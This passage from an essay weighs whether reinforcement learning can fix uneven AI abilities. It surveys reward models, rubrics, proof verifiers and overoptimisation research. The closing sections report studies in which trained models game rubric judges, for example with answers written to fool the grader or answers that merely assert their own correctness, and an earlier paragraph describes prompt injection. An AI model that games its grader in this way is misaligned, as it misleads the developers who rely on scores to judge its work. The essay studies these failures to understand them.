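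The history of the field gives this explanation some support. Mollick points out that hard mathematics was beyond AI until recently, and that AI improved at it rapidly once it became an obvious obstacle. He borrows the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for a single weak point that holds back a whole system. When a laboratory fixes one, models can suddenly gain abilities that looked far off. In his example, models had been able to summarise a book for a presentation for over a year, but their slides were dull because they had to build them in code. Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro then made it possible to produce whole slides as images.

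GDPval contains a smaller but more direct test. Many of GPT-5's losses came from bad formatting, so Patwardhan and colleagues gave it general instructions to turn its documents into images, look at them and fix what was wrong. It then inspected its work this way in 97% of attempts, up from 15%. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and its win rate rose by five points. The model could already inspect its work but usually didn't. RL ought to close this kind of gap easily, since it only has to make an existing behaviour more frequent.

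Morris and colleagues suggest that RLVR may increase jaggedness because it pushes a model towards specific goals. They haven't tested this, but if they are right, models' weaknesses partly reflect what developers chose to train them on. They also claim that jaggedness is a structural property of current architectures and ways of scaling, but the evidence they cite doesn't fully support this. It includes abilities that seem to appear unpredictably as models grow, which other researchers attribute to the way the tests are scored, and a 2013 finding that neural networks have odd blind spots. Neither shows that training can't fix a particular weakness once someone has found it.

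The other explanations have to be taken one at a time, because RL would help with some of them far more than others.

**Some tasks depend on context that won't fit into text.** Toner contrasts a programmer, who can paste a codebase into a model, with a colleague who manages research grants at Georgetown University. The colleague has to use several awkward portals, know which guidance documents are out of date, and know whom to ask for an exception and whether to call or email them. Much of that information exists only in people's heads.

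Patwardhan and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem. They shortened the GDPval prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, largely because it struggled to work out the context. RL can train models to look through files and ask sensible questions, using simulated offices where a developer has hidden the necessary information. But it can't teach a model in advance which administrator at Georgetown grants exceptions, something a new employee learns over several months on the job. So RL would plausibly remove the part of the gap that comes from not looking for information. The rest depends on whether the model has access to the people who know the answers and can remember what they tell it.

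**Models are weak at perception.** Toner recalls that the best models of 2024 answered about half the questions on a test of PhD-level science but couldn't reliably count how many times two lines crossed. Mollick wrote that vision systems weren't yet good enough at reading medical images to replace doctors. Poor perception also explains much of agents' failure on the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues found that many agents couldn't check their own work in architecture, games and web design, where checking means looking at the result and using it.

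The Center for AI Safety ran into the same weakness when it built an automated judge. The judge, which had been tuned on older models, accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 made a malformed 3D model of a bathroom and then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of the room. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at the shape.

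A lack of rewards doesn't easily explain the gaps in perception, because many perceptual tasks are very easy to verify. A program can draw two lines, count how often they cross, and produce a million such puzzles overnight. A lack of practice could still explain the gaps, since developers may not have trained models much on these tasks. More training would plausibly close most of the gap, but RL may not be enough by itself. If a model's visual system discards the detail it needs, every attempt will be a guess, and better pictures in pretraining or a better visual system may have to come first.

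Language models don't permanently learn from the new tasks they do, which Mollick regards as a major source of jaggedness. He cites an attempt to map AI ability that found very little improvement in memory, while reading, mathematics and reasoning improved quickly. A person who makes a mistake with a client will probably avoid it the next time, but a model with fixed weights starts each new conversation unchanged, except for any notes its developers or users have given it.

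More RL of the usual kind doesn't remove this limit, because the model stops learning when training ends. More practice at accounting makes a model a better accountant on its first day at a company, but it doesn't make the model improve with time on the job. RL can teach a model to write and consult useful notes, which may be enough for some jobs. For others, the model would need some form of continual learning, which is a different technical problem. This limit is the clearest case against premise 1.

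Some tasks involve adversaries. A team of scientists using AI wants it to succeed, but a shop on the open web also has to deal with people who want it to fail, and an army faces much more serious opposition. Toner thinks adversaries are already holding back the use of agents through attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or message and the model follows them. Friendly customers can cause trouble too. When Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office, employees asked for tungsten cubes, and Claude started selling metal objects at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost.

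RL is well suited to practising against known attacks, since a developer can often check automatically whether an attack worked, and another model can generate new ones. It can't guarantee success against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Real opponents adapt and look for the attacks a model handles worst, so a high average success rate gives limited protection. But people fall for scams too. RL could plausibly bring models to the level of a careful employee, which would be enough to meet the forecast, without making them safe enough for every use. A trick that works on one copy of a model is also likely to work on all the others, which isn't true of employees.

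**Physical work and working relationships.** RL on text won't give a language model a body. Some laboratories can already automate mixing and measuring materials, but Toner's husband builds parts in a machine shop, finds that they don't quite work, and builds others. If we leave physical tasks out of the forecast, the lack of a body matters only for cognitive work that depends on physical experience, like the older scientist's advice. Nobody has shown whether reading what other people have written about such experience is enough for a model.

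Toner makes a similar point about relationships. A model can get on well with one person over text, and the canvassing study suggests that it can be very persuasive. Managing a video call between people with different interests, some of whom have known each other for years, is a different skill. RL could help with the conversation on such calls if developers found a realistic way for models to practise it. Building trust over years of working together would again require memory.

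Mollick also lists bottlenecks other than gaps in ability. A model may find promising drugs much faster than people do, but patients in a clinical trial still need time to take them, and regulators need time to review the results. These delays limit how much use people get from AI, but they don't count against the forecast, because the best human researcher has to wait just as long.

So premise 1 is right about many of the gaps, and probably about most of those in a single piece of computer work, such as careless formatting, missed instructions and poor visual checking. It is wrong about lasting memory and only partly right about unwritten context. The tests above mostly leave those two out, so a model could score 100% on both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index and still be unable to learn a job. Brand and Burnham stress that both tests give the model everything it needs at once, with no discussion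 afterwards, so a high score would point to a very good assistant rather than a replacement for an employee.

### Does unevenness stop mattering?

One reply, which Mollick attributes to the writer Tomas Pueyo, is that human ability stays roughly constant while AI ability keeps rising. On this view, a model may remain worse at running a vending machine than at other tasks, but that won't matter once it runs one better than any person. Jaggedness would then only determine how far ahead of us the model is at each task.

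Morris and colleagues offer a way to put numbers on this. For each task, they take the model's score, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation. The result is the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below people, and they cap it at 3 in either direction. Their jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across tasks. A model that is equally far above people at everything gets an index of zero, and so does one that is equally far below. They work through an example with two older models and two tests, a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles:

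| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.29 | +0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 3 Pro is still jagged, but it scores above the human average on both tests. This is a simple case of Pueyo's argument. With only two tasks, the lower score always equals the average minus the index, so the model beats the human average on both as soon as its average exceeds its index.

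The example makes the argument look a little stronger than it is. The mathematics test has a maximum of 15 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro already had 13.2, so its result could have risen only from 1.99 to 2.50, however much better the next model was. Some of the apparent smoothing comes from the visual puzzles having far more room for improvement. The human averages aren't equivalent either, because the people who sit the mathematics competition are unusually good at mathematics. Most importantly, the forecast is about every task, and with thousands of tasks the lowest result can be far below the average even if the index is small.

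Coey also concludes from the reply that if models are very uneven, their average skill will be far beyond human level by the time their worst skill reaches it. Anyone who waits for the last silly mistake to disappear before taking AI seriously will therefore do so very late. Coey thinks science might not even be the last area where models match humans, and imagines a model that could repeat Einstein's discoveries of 1905 but still sell business software less well than the best human.

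This is a good argument against using a model's worst mistakes to dismiss everything else it can do. It doesn't show that the forecast is true, because it assumes that the worst skill will keep improving, which is the point in dispute. Toner accepts that AI may eventually become better than people at most or all things, and disputes only that we can ignore the order in which this happens. Mollick is more doubtful, because he thinks a problem like memory could prove harder than researchers expect and leave AI unable to do some human tasks indefinitely. Whether the weak skills improve along with the strong ones depends partly on how far training in one area carries over to another. A skill that depends on something the model lacks could stay where it is while all the others improve, just as the 20-step job stays at 50% when the other 19 steps become perfect.

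Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, though they say a sufficiently advanced system might end it by finding its own weaknesses and teaching itself to overcome them. Such a system would have to be good at AI research, including the parts that go beyond engineering, which is where the agents got stuck in the two case studies from July 2026.

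## Ways to grade open-ended work

Researchers have published several methods that test premise 2, and all of them produce scores that GRPO can use. The methods take their standard of good work from different sources, including raters' preferences, checklists, reference answers and real results. They also differ in whether the grader can recognise work better than its own. If it can't, training will tend to stall at about the grader's level.

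### Learning what people prefer

The reward model in RLHF gives each output a score, r. Its training adjusts the scores until they predict people's choices between pairs of outputs as well as possible under this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If A and B have equal scores, people should choose A half the time. If A leads by one point, they should choose it 73% of the time, and if by two points, 88%. Once the predictions are good, the reward model can score millions of outputs that no person has read.

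The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 points to every output's score would change nothing. A reward model can therefore rank eight legal memos without indicating that all eight are useless.

The gap between two scores also depends on how many raters agree on which output is better, not on how much better it is. Suppose 99% of raters prefer an essay to a copy of it with an obvious spelling mistake. The formula puts these two 4.6 points apart. Suppose another pair of essays differ in that one makes a sound argument and the other a subtly flawed one, but only 60% of raters prefer the sound essay because few notice the flaw. The formula puts these two 0.4 points apart. If a model is trained on such scores, fixing the spelling raises its reward about 11 times as much as fixing the argument.

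*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) warns that reward models tend to pick up superficial features, such as the length and formatting of an answer, and that they need many comparisons. The raters who make these comparisons supply the standard, so they must be able to tell good work from better work, even if they couldn't do the work themselves. Comparing professional work takes experts and time. The comparisons in GDPval took over an hour each, so 10,000 of them would take one person about five working years.

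A cheaper method is to ask an existing language model for a score, say from 1 to 10. This needs no new comparisons, but the model applies whatever unwritten standard it picked up in training.

### Scoring against a rubric

Teachers have long used rubrics to make their marking more consistent. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, defines a rubric as a set of explicit criteria that a grader can check independently of one another. A rubric shows which criteria a poor answer failed, which is hard to tell from a single overall score.

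Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI ran one of the clearest tests of rubrics as a source of reward. They collected about 20,000 medical questions and about as many science questions, each with a reference answer. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones, each from the question and its reference answer. A rubric had 7.5 criteria on average, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake). Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, then made 16 attempts at each question, and GPT-4o-mini scored them against the rubric. The researchers used these scores to train Qwen with GRPO.

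In the simplest version, the reward is the total weight of the criteria that an answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. One of the medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, the usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the doctor should give only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous. The table applies a slightly simplified version of the rubric to three invented answers. Answer A recommends the full 780 mEq and shows the calculation. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains the danger, but doesn't calculate anything. Answer C recommends 150 mEq, explains the danger and shows the calculation.

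| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | yes | no | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | no | yes | yes |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | no | yes | yes |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | yes | no | yes |
| Uses the patient's data | 0.7 | yes | no | yes |
| Interprets the blood test | 0.3 | no | no | no |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | no | yes | yes |
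| **Reward** | 5.3 | **0.45** | **0.49** | **0.94** |

Answer A recommends five times the right dose but scores almost as well as answer B. This does little harm if A, B and C are in the same group, because their advantages are −0.79, −0.62 and +1.41, so the model learns to write more answers like C. But suppose the model can't yet produce C, and B leaves out the explanation of the partial dose. B's reward then falls to 0.36, below A's, and a group of answers like A and B would train the model towards the overdose.

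Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed weighted sum could be brittle. They got their best results overall by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. A judge that looks at the whole answer can treat a dangerous dose as disqualifying even if the arithmetic is neat, but the paper doesn't establish that this is why the method did better.

The main test was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations about health with rubrics written by physicians. Training with rubrics gave a score up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training with the same judge and no rubric. The same model, GPT-4o-mini, graded both the training and the test, so part of the gain could come from learning what this judge likes. It is reassuring that there was also a gain of up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test, where the answers are known. A smaller experiment, which used 3,500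 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing, separates the sources of the improvement:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, without RL | 20.4% |
| Judge alone | 23.9% |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge with a model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge with a human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Judge with a model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

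The rubric that a model wrote without seeing a reference answer added 8.1 points, even though it contained no new information from an expert. Human-written rubrics did no better than model-written ones, as long as the model had a good answer to work from. Scale AI sells data made by human experts, so it had no commercial reason to want that result.

The experiments also give some evidence that a model can grade work better than it could produce itself. When Qwen-7B-Instruct, which is the same size as the model being trained, wrote the rubrics without reference answers, the final score was 31.9%, compared with 32.4% for rubrics by o3-mini and 34.2% for rubrics by GPT-4o. In a separate test with Qwen-7B-Instruct as the judge, the trained model reached 26.7% when the judge had a rubric and 22.0% when it didn't. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge and a rubric, it reached 27.9%. Checking whether an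 answer mentions the risk of overcorrection is easier than remembering to mention it. But this evidence comes from training a weak model on short questions, where it could improve a lot and still be below expert level.

### Who should write the rubrics?

If models can write rubrics, a developer can have as many as the computing budget allows. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) produced about 110,000 in *RubricHub*. Several frontier models wrote criteria for each prompt, and another step merged them. A model then compared two excellent answers and added criteria for whatever set them apart. For example, "the code is correct" might become "the code handles an unusual input within a certain running time". This comparison is meant to address the problem that a grader may recognise competent work but not excellent work. Qwen3-235B, a strong open model, averaged only about 0.6 on the finished rubrics,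 which left plenty of room for improvement.

Li and colleagues wrote better rubrics for Gunjal and colleagues' questions, which raised a 14-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1. Their full method, which first has the model imitate high-scoring answers, raised the score to 69.3, compared with 67.2 for GPT-5.

That doesn't mean the small model had become a better doctor than GPT-5, because HealthBench scores answers against a rubric, and training on medical rubrics with over 30 criteria each on average prepared the model very well for this kind of test. Training for science and writing also produced large improvements, but left the model behind GPT-5. The science version got 58.5% on a multiple-choice science test, up from 38.8% before training, while GPT-5 got 85.7%. The writing version scored 70.4 on a creative writing test, up from 36.0, while GPT-5 scored 84.0.

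Other studies found similar results, mostly with small models. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) improved three small models on every reported measure, by 2.7% to 69% in relative terms, though the strongest of the three gained at most 9.4% on any measure. GPT-4.1-mini graded the training and GPT-4.1 graded the results, so the two graders may well share some preferences. Models trained on rubrics from *RubricArmor* (2026) beat other automatic methods in 13 of 15 comparisons.

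Researchers still judge automatic rubrics against ones written by experts. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, report that their rubrics' scores agreed with those from expert-written rubrics 9% better than the best rival method's did. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models capture the general intent of human-written medical rubrics but miss their fine-grained clinical criteria. Showing the model human-written rubrics for similar questions helped more than training it to write rubrics. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that automatic rubrics put too much weight on qualities like clarity and relevance and too little on the knowledge a particular task requires.

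An example from Gunjal and colleagues' data shows how this can happen. The question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and what effect "immulcifiers" have, apparently a misspelling of emulsifiers. The expert's entire reference answer is that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol. The model that wrote the rubric therefore had to invent most of the seven criteria used to train the other model, including an important one that requires the answer to explain immulcifiers.

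A developer can also try to get more from a small amount of expert time. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) has a model write five candidate rubrics for each pair of outputs that a person has compared, and keeps only the rubrics that lead a separate check to pick the output the person chose. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), Bansal, Amer and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard asked experts to grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain their grades. They turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria and combined it with an automatic measure of whether the search found the right documents. With a pass/fail reward, only 6.5% of groups of outputs contained any difference in score for GRPO to learn from. The combined reward raised this to 44% and improved search results by up to 6%. This shows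 that a little expert judgement can make a reward more informative. But the experiment used general-knowledge questions with known answers, and the automatic part of the reward looked for those answers in the documents, so it doesn't show that the method works where nobody knows the answer.

A rubric is only useful if the judge applies it correctly. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Gemini 3 Flash with human graders on individual criteria for college chemistry answers. The model agreed with the humans 78.0% of the time, or 80.7% after seeing five graded examples. A much older model that other researchers had trained specifically for this task agreed 86.8% of the time, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a better grader.

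Rao and Callison-Burch also had Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade long research reports. The two models agreed on 78.5% of the criteria, a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on about 14 to 15% of the criteria for listing things or going into depth, but on 27.9% of those that called for critical analysis. So breaking the task into criteria still leaves the hard judgement in a few of them, and model judges are least consistent about those.

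A grader with errors like these can still be good enough to train on, as long as the errors are random. Under heavy training they may not stay random. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the case where a model learns to satisfy the rubric while its answers get worse. A rubric also can't give credit for a good idea that its author didn't think of. That matters little for the bicarbonate question but a lot for a research proposal, which may be good because its idea is new.

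### Rewarding the reasoning behind a reference answer

A developer who already has a good answer to a question can do without a grader. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so the developer can let it reason about the question and then measure the probability it assigns to that answer. Reasoning that makes the answer more probable gets a higher reward. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a training method called JEPO.

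Call the question x, the chain of thought c and the reference answer a\*. The aim is to raise the probability of a\* averaged over all the chains of thought that the model might write. It is hard to estimate the logarithm of that average directly from a few samples, so JEPO raises a lower bound on it instead:

log E[π(a\* | x, c)] ≥ E[log π(a\* | x, c)]

Here π is the probability the model assigns, and E is the average over chains of thought. The inequality, known as Jensen's inequality, holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms.

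Suppose the model writes one of two chains of thought, each half the time. After the good one it gives the reference answer a probability of 50%, and after the bad one a probability of 1%. The true average is 25.5%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to only 7.1%, because the 1% probability has a large negative logarithm. JEPO's better version draws several chains of thought and averages their probabilities before taking the logarithm. With two samples the bound rises to 13.4%, and it approaches 25.5% as the number of samples grows.

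Each update has two parts. The first, like ordinary RL, makes a chain of thought more likely if it gave the reference answer a higher probability than the other chains did. The second is plain imitation and trains the model to write the reference answer after its own reasoning.

On math problems with short answers, JEPO did about as well on the test set as RL with an automatic checker, and slightly better with a 70-billion-parameter model. It was more useful on a set of about 22,000 problems where the checker couldn't handle at least 40% of the answers. JEPO can learn from all of these problems, while ordinary RL can learn only from the ones the checker can handle. The researchers also combined the methods, using ordinary RL when at least one attempt passed and JEPO when none did. This partly fixes GRPO's dead zone, since a model can learn something from a problem it never solves if someone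 else has solved it.

The evidence on proofs is much weaker than the paper's title might suggest. Tang and colleagues, who presented the work at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, measured only the probability that the trained models assigned to the reference proofs in the test set. JEPO beat plain imitation on this measure at both model sizes. But the researchers didn't test whether the models could write correct proofs, because they considered long answers too hard for even frontier models to assess. A model can get better at predicting a textbook's proofs partly by learning the textbook's style. JEPO also needed imitation here, since progress levelled off at a worse score without it.

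JEPO judges a model's reasoning only against the reference answer. That is fine for a problem whose answer is 33, because every correct solution ends there. But two excellent legal memos on the same question may hardly have a sentence in common, so a chain of thought that would lead to a different but better memo could get a low reward. JEPO can teach a model to reason its way towards work as good as the examples, but it has no direct way to reward work that is better. It is most promising for fields with a large supply of excellent finished work. Tang and colleagues mention a similar method that Gurung and Lapata used for writing long stories.

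### Training a grader for proofs

The best evidence for premise 2 comes from proofs in ordinary language. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write proofs and grade them without a reference solution. Models trained only on final answers were bad at both. They could reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and they often accepted proofs with obvious mistakes.

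The researchers began with 17,503 competition problems that asked for a proof. One of DeepSeek's models wrote proofs for them, and mathematicians scored a sample: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The researchers then used RL to train a verifier to list the flaws in a proof and score it. The closer its score was to the mathematician's, the higher its reward.

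The verifier could still be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right score while citing mistakes that weren't there. Mathematicians therefore also rated the verifier's reports, and Shao and colleagues used the ratings to train a "meta-verifier", which checks whether the alleged mistakes are real and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the reports, as rated by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were as accurate as before.

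The third model, the prover, wrote a proof followed by an assessment of it. The verifier's score for the proof counted for 76% of the reward, and the accuracy of the self-assessment counted for 24%. If the explanations in the self-assessment are sound, the rewards work out like this:

| Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
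| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A prover that can't solve the problem does best to say so, but if it finds a mistake in its own proof, it does even better to fix the mistake before finishing. Without this training, the prover tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws in them.

As the prover improved, it made subtler mistakes, and the verifier sometimes missed them. Those proofs were useful new training material for the verifier, but they had to be graded correctly first. Shao and colleagues automated the grading by running the verifier many times on each proof and having the meta-verifier check every alleged mistake. If enough of the reports that gave the lowest score held up, the proof got that score. If no report of a mistake held up, it got a 1. The researchers discarded the unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training,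 this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and its scores agreed well with experts' scores in spot checks.

This works because it is easier to confirm a mistake than to find it, and repeated attempts make up for an unreliable search. If the verifier has a 20% chance of detecting a certain flaw, eight independent attempts will all miss it 17% of the time, and 64 almost never will. More attempts don't help with a type of flaw the verifier can never detect. The prover could learn to make that type of mistake, and the automatic labels would mark its proofs as correct.

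Human experts graded the final results, so the scores don't depend on the verifier's grades. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. This took a lot of computation. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs and 64 assessments of each one, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. The hardest olympiad problems remained difficult for it.

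The same model wrote and verified the proofs in these tests. So a model can recognise proofs that are better than the ones it usually writes, and training on its own grades can improve the proofs it writes. The mathematicians' scores set the original standard, but the method extended it to harder proofs than the ones they had marked.

Less is public about the other olympiad results of 2025. Shao and colleagues note that a version of Google DeepMind's Deep Think, working in ordinary language, reached gold-medal standard at the IMO. This shows that the system could write proofs that human judges accepted, but not how Google graded its attempts in training, so Shao and colleagues go a little too far in taking it as proof that language models can verify complex proofs. They also cite work by Huang and Yang in which an existing model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, improved its solutions by checking and revising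 them.

It isn't clear how far this method would work outside mathematics. A proof is correct if it has no gaps and fails if it has even one, so searching for mistakes comes close to measuring what matters. But a legal memo without mistakes may still miss the best argument, and a novel without mistakes may be dull. Repeated checking could make memos more accurate, which would be very valuable, but the verifier would need some other way to recognise an excellent one. It would also need experts who agree well enough to provide the first few thousand scores.

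### Changing the task, or waiting for the result

A developer can sometimes turn a task into one that a program can check, instead of building a better grader. Mathematicians do this with proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle, which check formal proofs. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used this approach, and a great deal of computation, to reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 IMO. Seed-Prover later solved five of the six 2025 problems with formal proofs.

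A proof assistant can check proofs that it could not produce itself, because checking a proof does not require finding one. It checks each proof against the rules of logic and a formal statement of the problem written by a person.

Outside mathematics, formalisation usually covers only part of the task. Li and colleagues use programs to check criteria such as word count and format, and a model to judge criteria such as tone and depth of reasoning. Bansal and colleagues judge a search query partly by how high the right documents appear in the results, which is sensible because the purpose of the query is to find those documents. There is no equally good measure for a novel, because the things a program can count, such as its words, characters or sales, are not why people want novels to be better.

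A developer can also do without a grader and wait for real outcomes, such as whether a customer renews a subscription or whether a drug works. Outcomes can show that work is better than an expert would have recognised, which makes them attractive for training models to match or surpass the best humans.

Outcomes such as customer renewals are also slow and noisy. Suppose that 10% of customers renew after an ordinary reply to a complaint and 11% renew after a better one. To have a good chance of detecting this difference, a company would need to try each kind of reply on about 15,000 customers. That is feasible for a chatbot with millions of users, but not for a law firm with 200 clients. User ratings are much quicker, since people can rate an answer as soon as they have read it, but they again measure what people like at first sight. Someone who gets confident, friendly and wrong tax advice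 may rate it highly and discover the mistake a year later.

### The rumoured universal verifier

Each of these methods needs something specific to the field, such as expert scores, good reference answers or a formal language. A "universal verifier" would presumably be a single grader that works across many fields. The rumours about OpenAI that The Decoder described aren't evidence for premise 2 without a published method or test result.

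The closest published work to a universal verifier is a study by Su and colleagues, cited by Gunjal and colleagues, in which one reward model supervised training in medicine, chemistry, psychology and economics without adjustments for each field. But that study extended RLVR, which relies on questions with known answers, and checking an economics answer against an answer key is much easier than recognising a good new idea in economics. DeepSeek's verifier works without an answer key, but only for proofs. A universal verifier would have to work across many fields without an answer key, and no published system does this yet for work like legal memos or business plans.

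## When the score rises but the work does not improve

Premise 3 is that the work keeps improving along with the score throughout long training. This is usually true at first, because a grader that agrees with experts about most answers will mostly reward the better ones. But training changes the answers, and after thousands of rounds the grader is scoring work unlike anything its developers tested it on. Any type of bad answer that it wrongly accepts has also had time to become common. Overoptimisation means training so hard against an imperfect grader that the score keeps rising while the quality of the work stalls or falls.

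### An experiment from 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models that are now very old. Tracking real quality throughout training would have taken a huge number of human ratings, so they replaced the people with a large reward model, the "gold" grader, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold grader compared 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, the proxies, to predict its choices. They then trained a language model to score well with a proxy and tracked its gold score.

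They also needed to measure how far training had moved the model from its starting point. For this they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = E[ln(π(y) / π₀(y))]

Here y is an output from the trained model, π(y) is the probability that the trained model writes it, and π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model writes it. E is the average over these outputs. If training changes nothing, KL is zero. If the model now always gives an answer that it used to give once in 1,000 attempts, KL is ln 1000, or about 6.9.

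With d as the square root of KL and the starting model's quality set to zero, the gold score under RL followed this formula:

true reward = d(α − β ln d)

A higher α makes quality rise faster, and a higher β makes the gains fade sooner. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25. It assumes that the proxy score rises by one point per unit of d, because Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores eventually grew roughly in proportion to d.

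| Distance d | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 30 | 4.5 |
| 40 | 40 | 3.1 |
| 55 | 55 | about 0 |

True quality peaks near d = 20 and falls back to its starting level near d = 55. A developer who sees only the proxy score has no reason to stop at either point.

The fall must come from systematic grading mistakes, because random ones can't explain it. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Each extra point of score then brings half a point of quality on average, so quality rises more slowly than the score but doesn't fall. Gao and colleagues think most systematic mistakes arise when training pushes outputs beyond the range the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy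 will reward length, and the language model's answers will grow past the point where more length helps.

Larger proxies had a lower β and about the same α. In the example, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from d = 20 to d = 55 and more than doubles its height, from 5.0 to 10.9, so a somewhat better grader can support much more useful training. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than guessing. The size of the language model made less difference. A model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion and had about the same gap between its proxy and gold scores.

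*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as a substitute for the truth. Correcting for length did not fix overoptimization and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier research often took the proxy as given, without examining how much training a certain amount of preference data can support.

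But the gold grader was itself a model, so the experiment leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what people want. Gao and colleagues also warned that the formula might not hold for models that could manipulate their graders, which their own models could not do.

### Rubrics and model judges

A rubric ought to be harder to exploit than a reward model, since an answer has to meet specific criteria. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, tested this directly for a grader that applies rubrics to answers about images. On ordinary answers, it handled 95.0% of the criteria correctly. The researchers, who work at Huawei, then had it grade 1,000 answers that they had constructed to be bad in four different ways:

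| Type of bad answer | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly accepted without the checking program |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Never commits to a final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Written to fool the grader | 18.0% | 21.2% |

In the standard version, the grader extracts a value such as a time or a number from the answer, and a program compares it with the correct value. Without the program, the grader's accuracy on ordinary answers was 95.3%, slightly higher than with it. A developer who tested the grader only on ordinary answers would have seen no reason to keep the program, even though it made the grader harder to fool.

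*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning (2026)* describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. The biases include a preference for long answers, for flattery, and for answers that assert their own quality. Training can raise the score by increasing the bias term while true quality stays the same or falls. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports an example of the last bias: a judge gave high scores to answers that merely claimed to be correct. Scores fell when the researchers required the judge to quote the passage that met each criterion. In one run from the same paper, all eight answers received full marks on 41.2% of prompts at one checkpoint, so the rubric score could no longer be used to rank them.

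Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with rubrics from RubricHub. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, as Gunjal and colleagues had, and others used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs much more to run. Every 25 steps, a panel of three frontier models scored the trained model's answers with the same rubrics, but these scores were not used in training.

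With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training score rose sharply, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. The researchers looked at criteria for which the model had only just begun to get credit. The share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65% by the end in medicine, and from 63% to 75% in science. The model's score on HealthBench, which involved neither the judge nor the panel, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with a reward model instead of a rubric.

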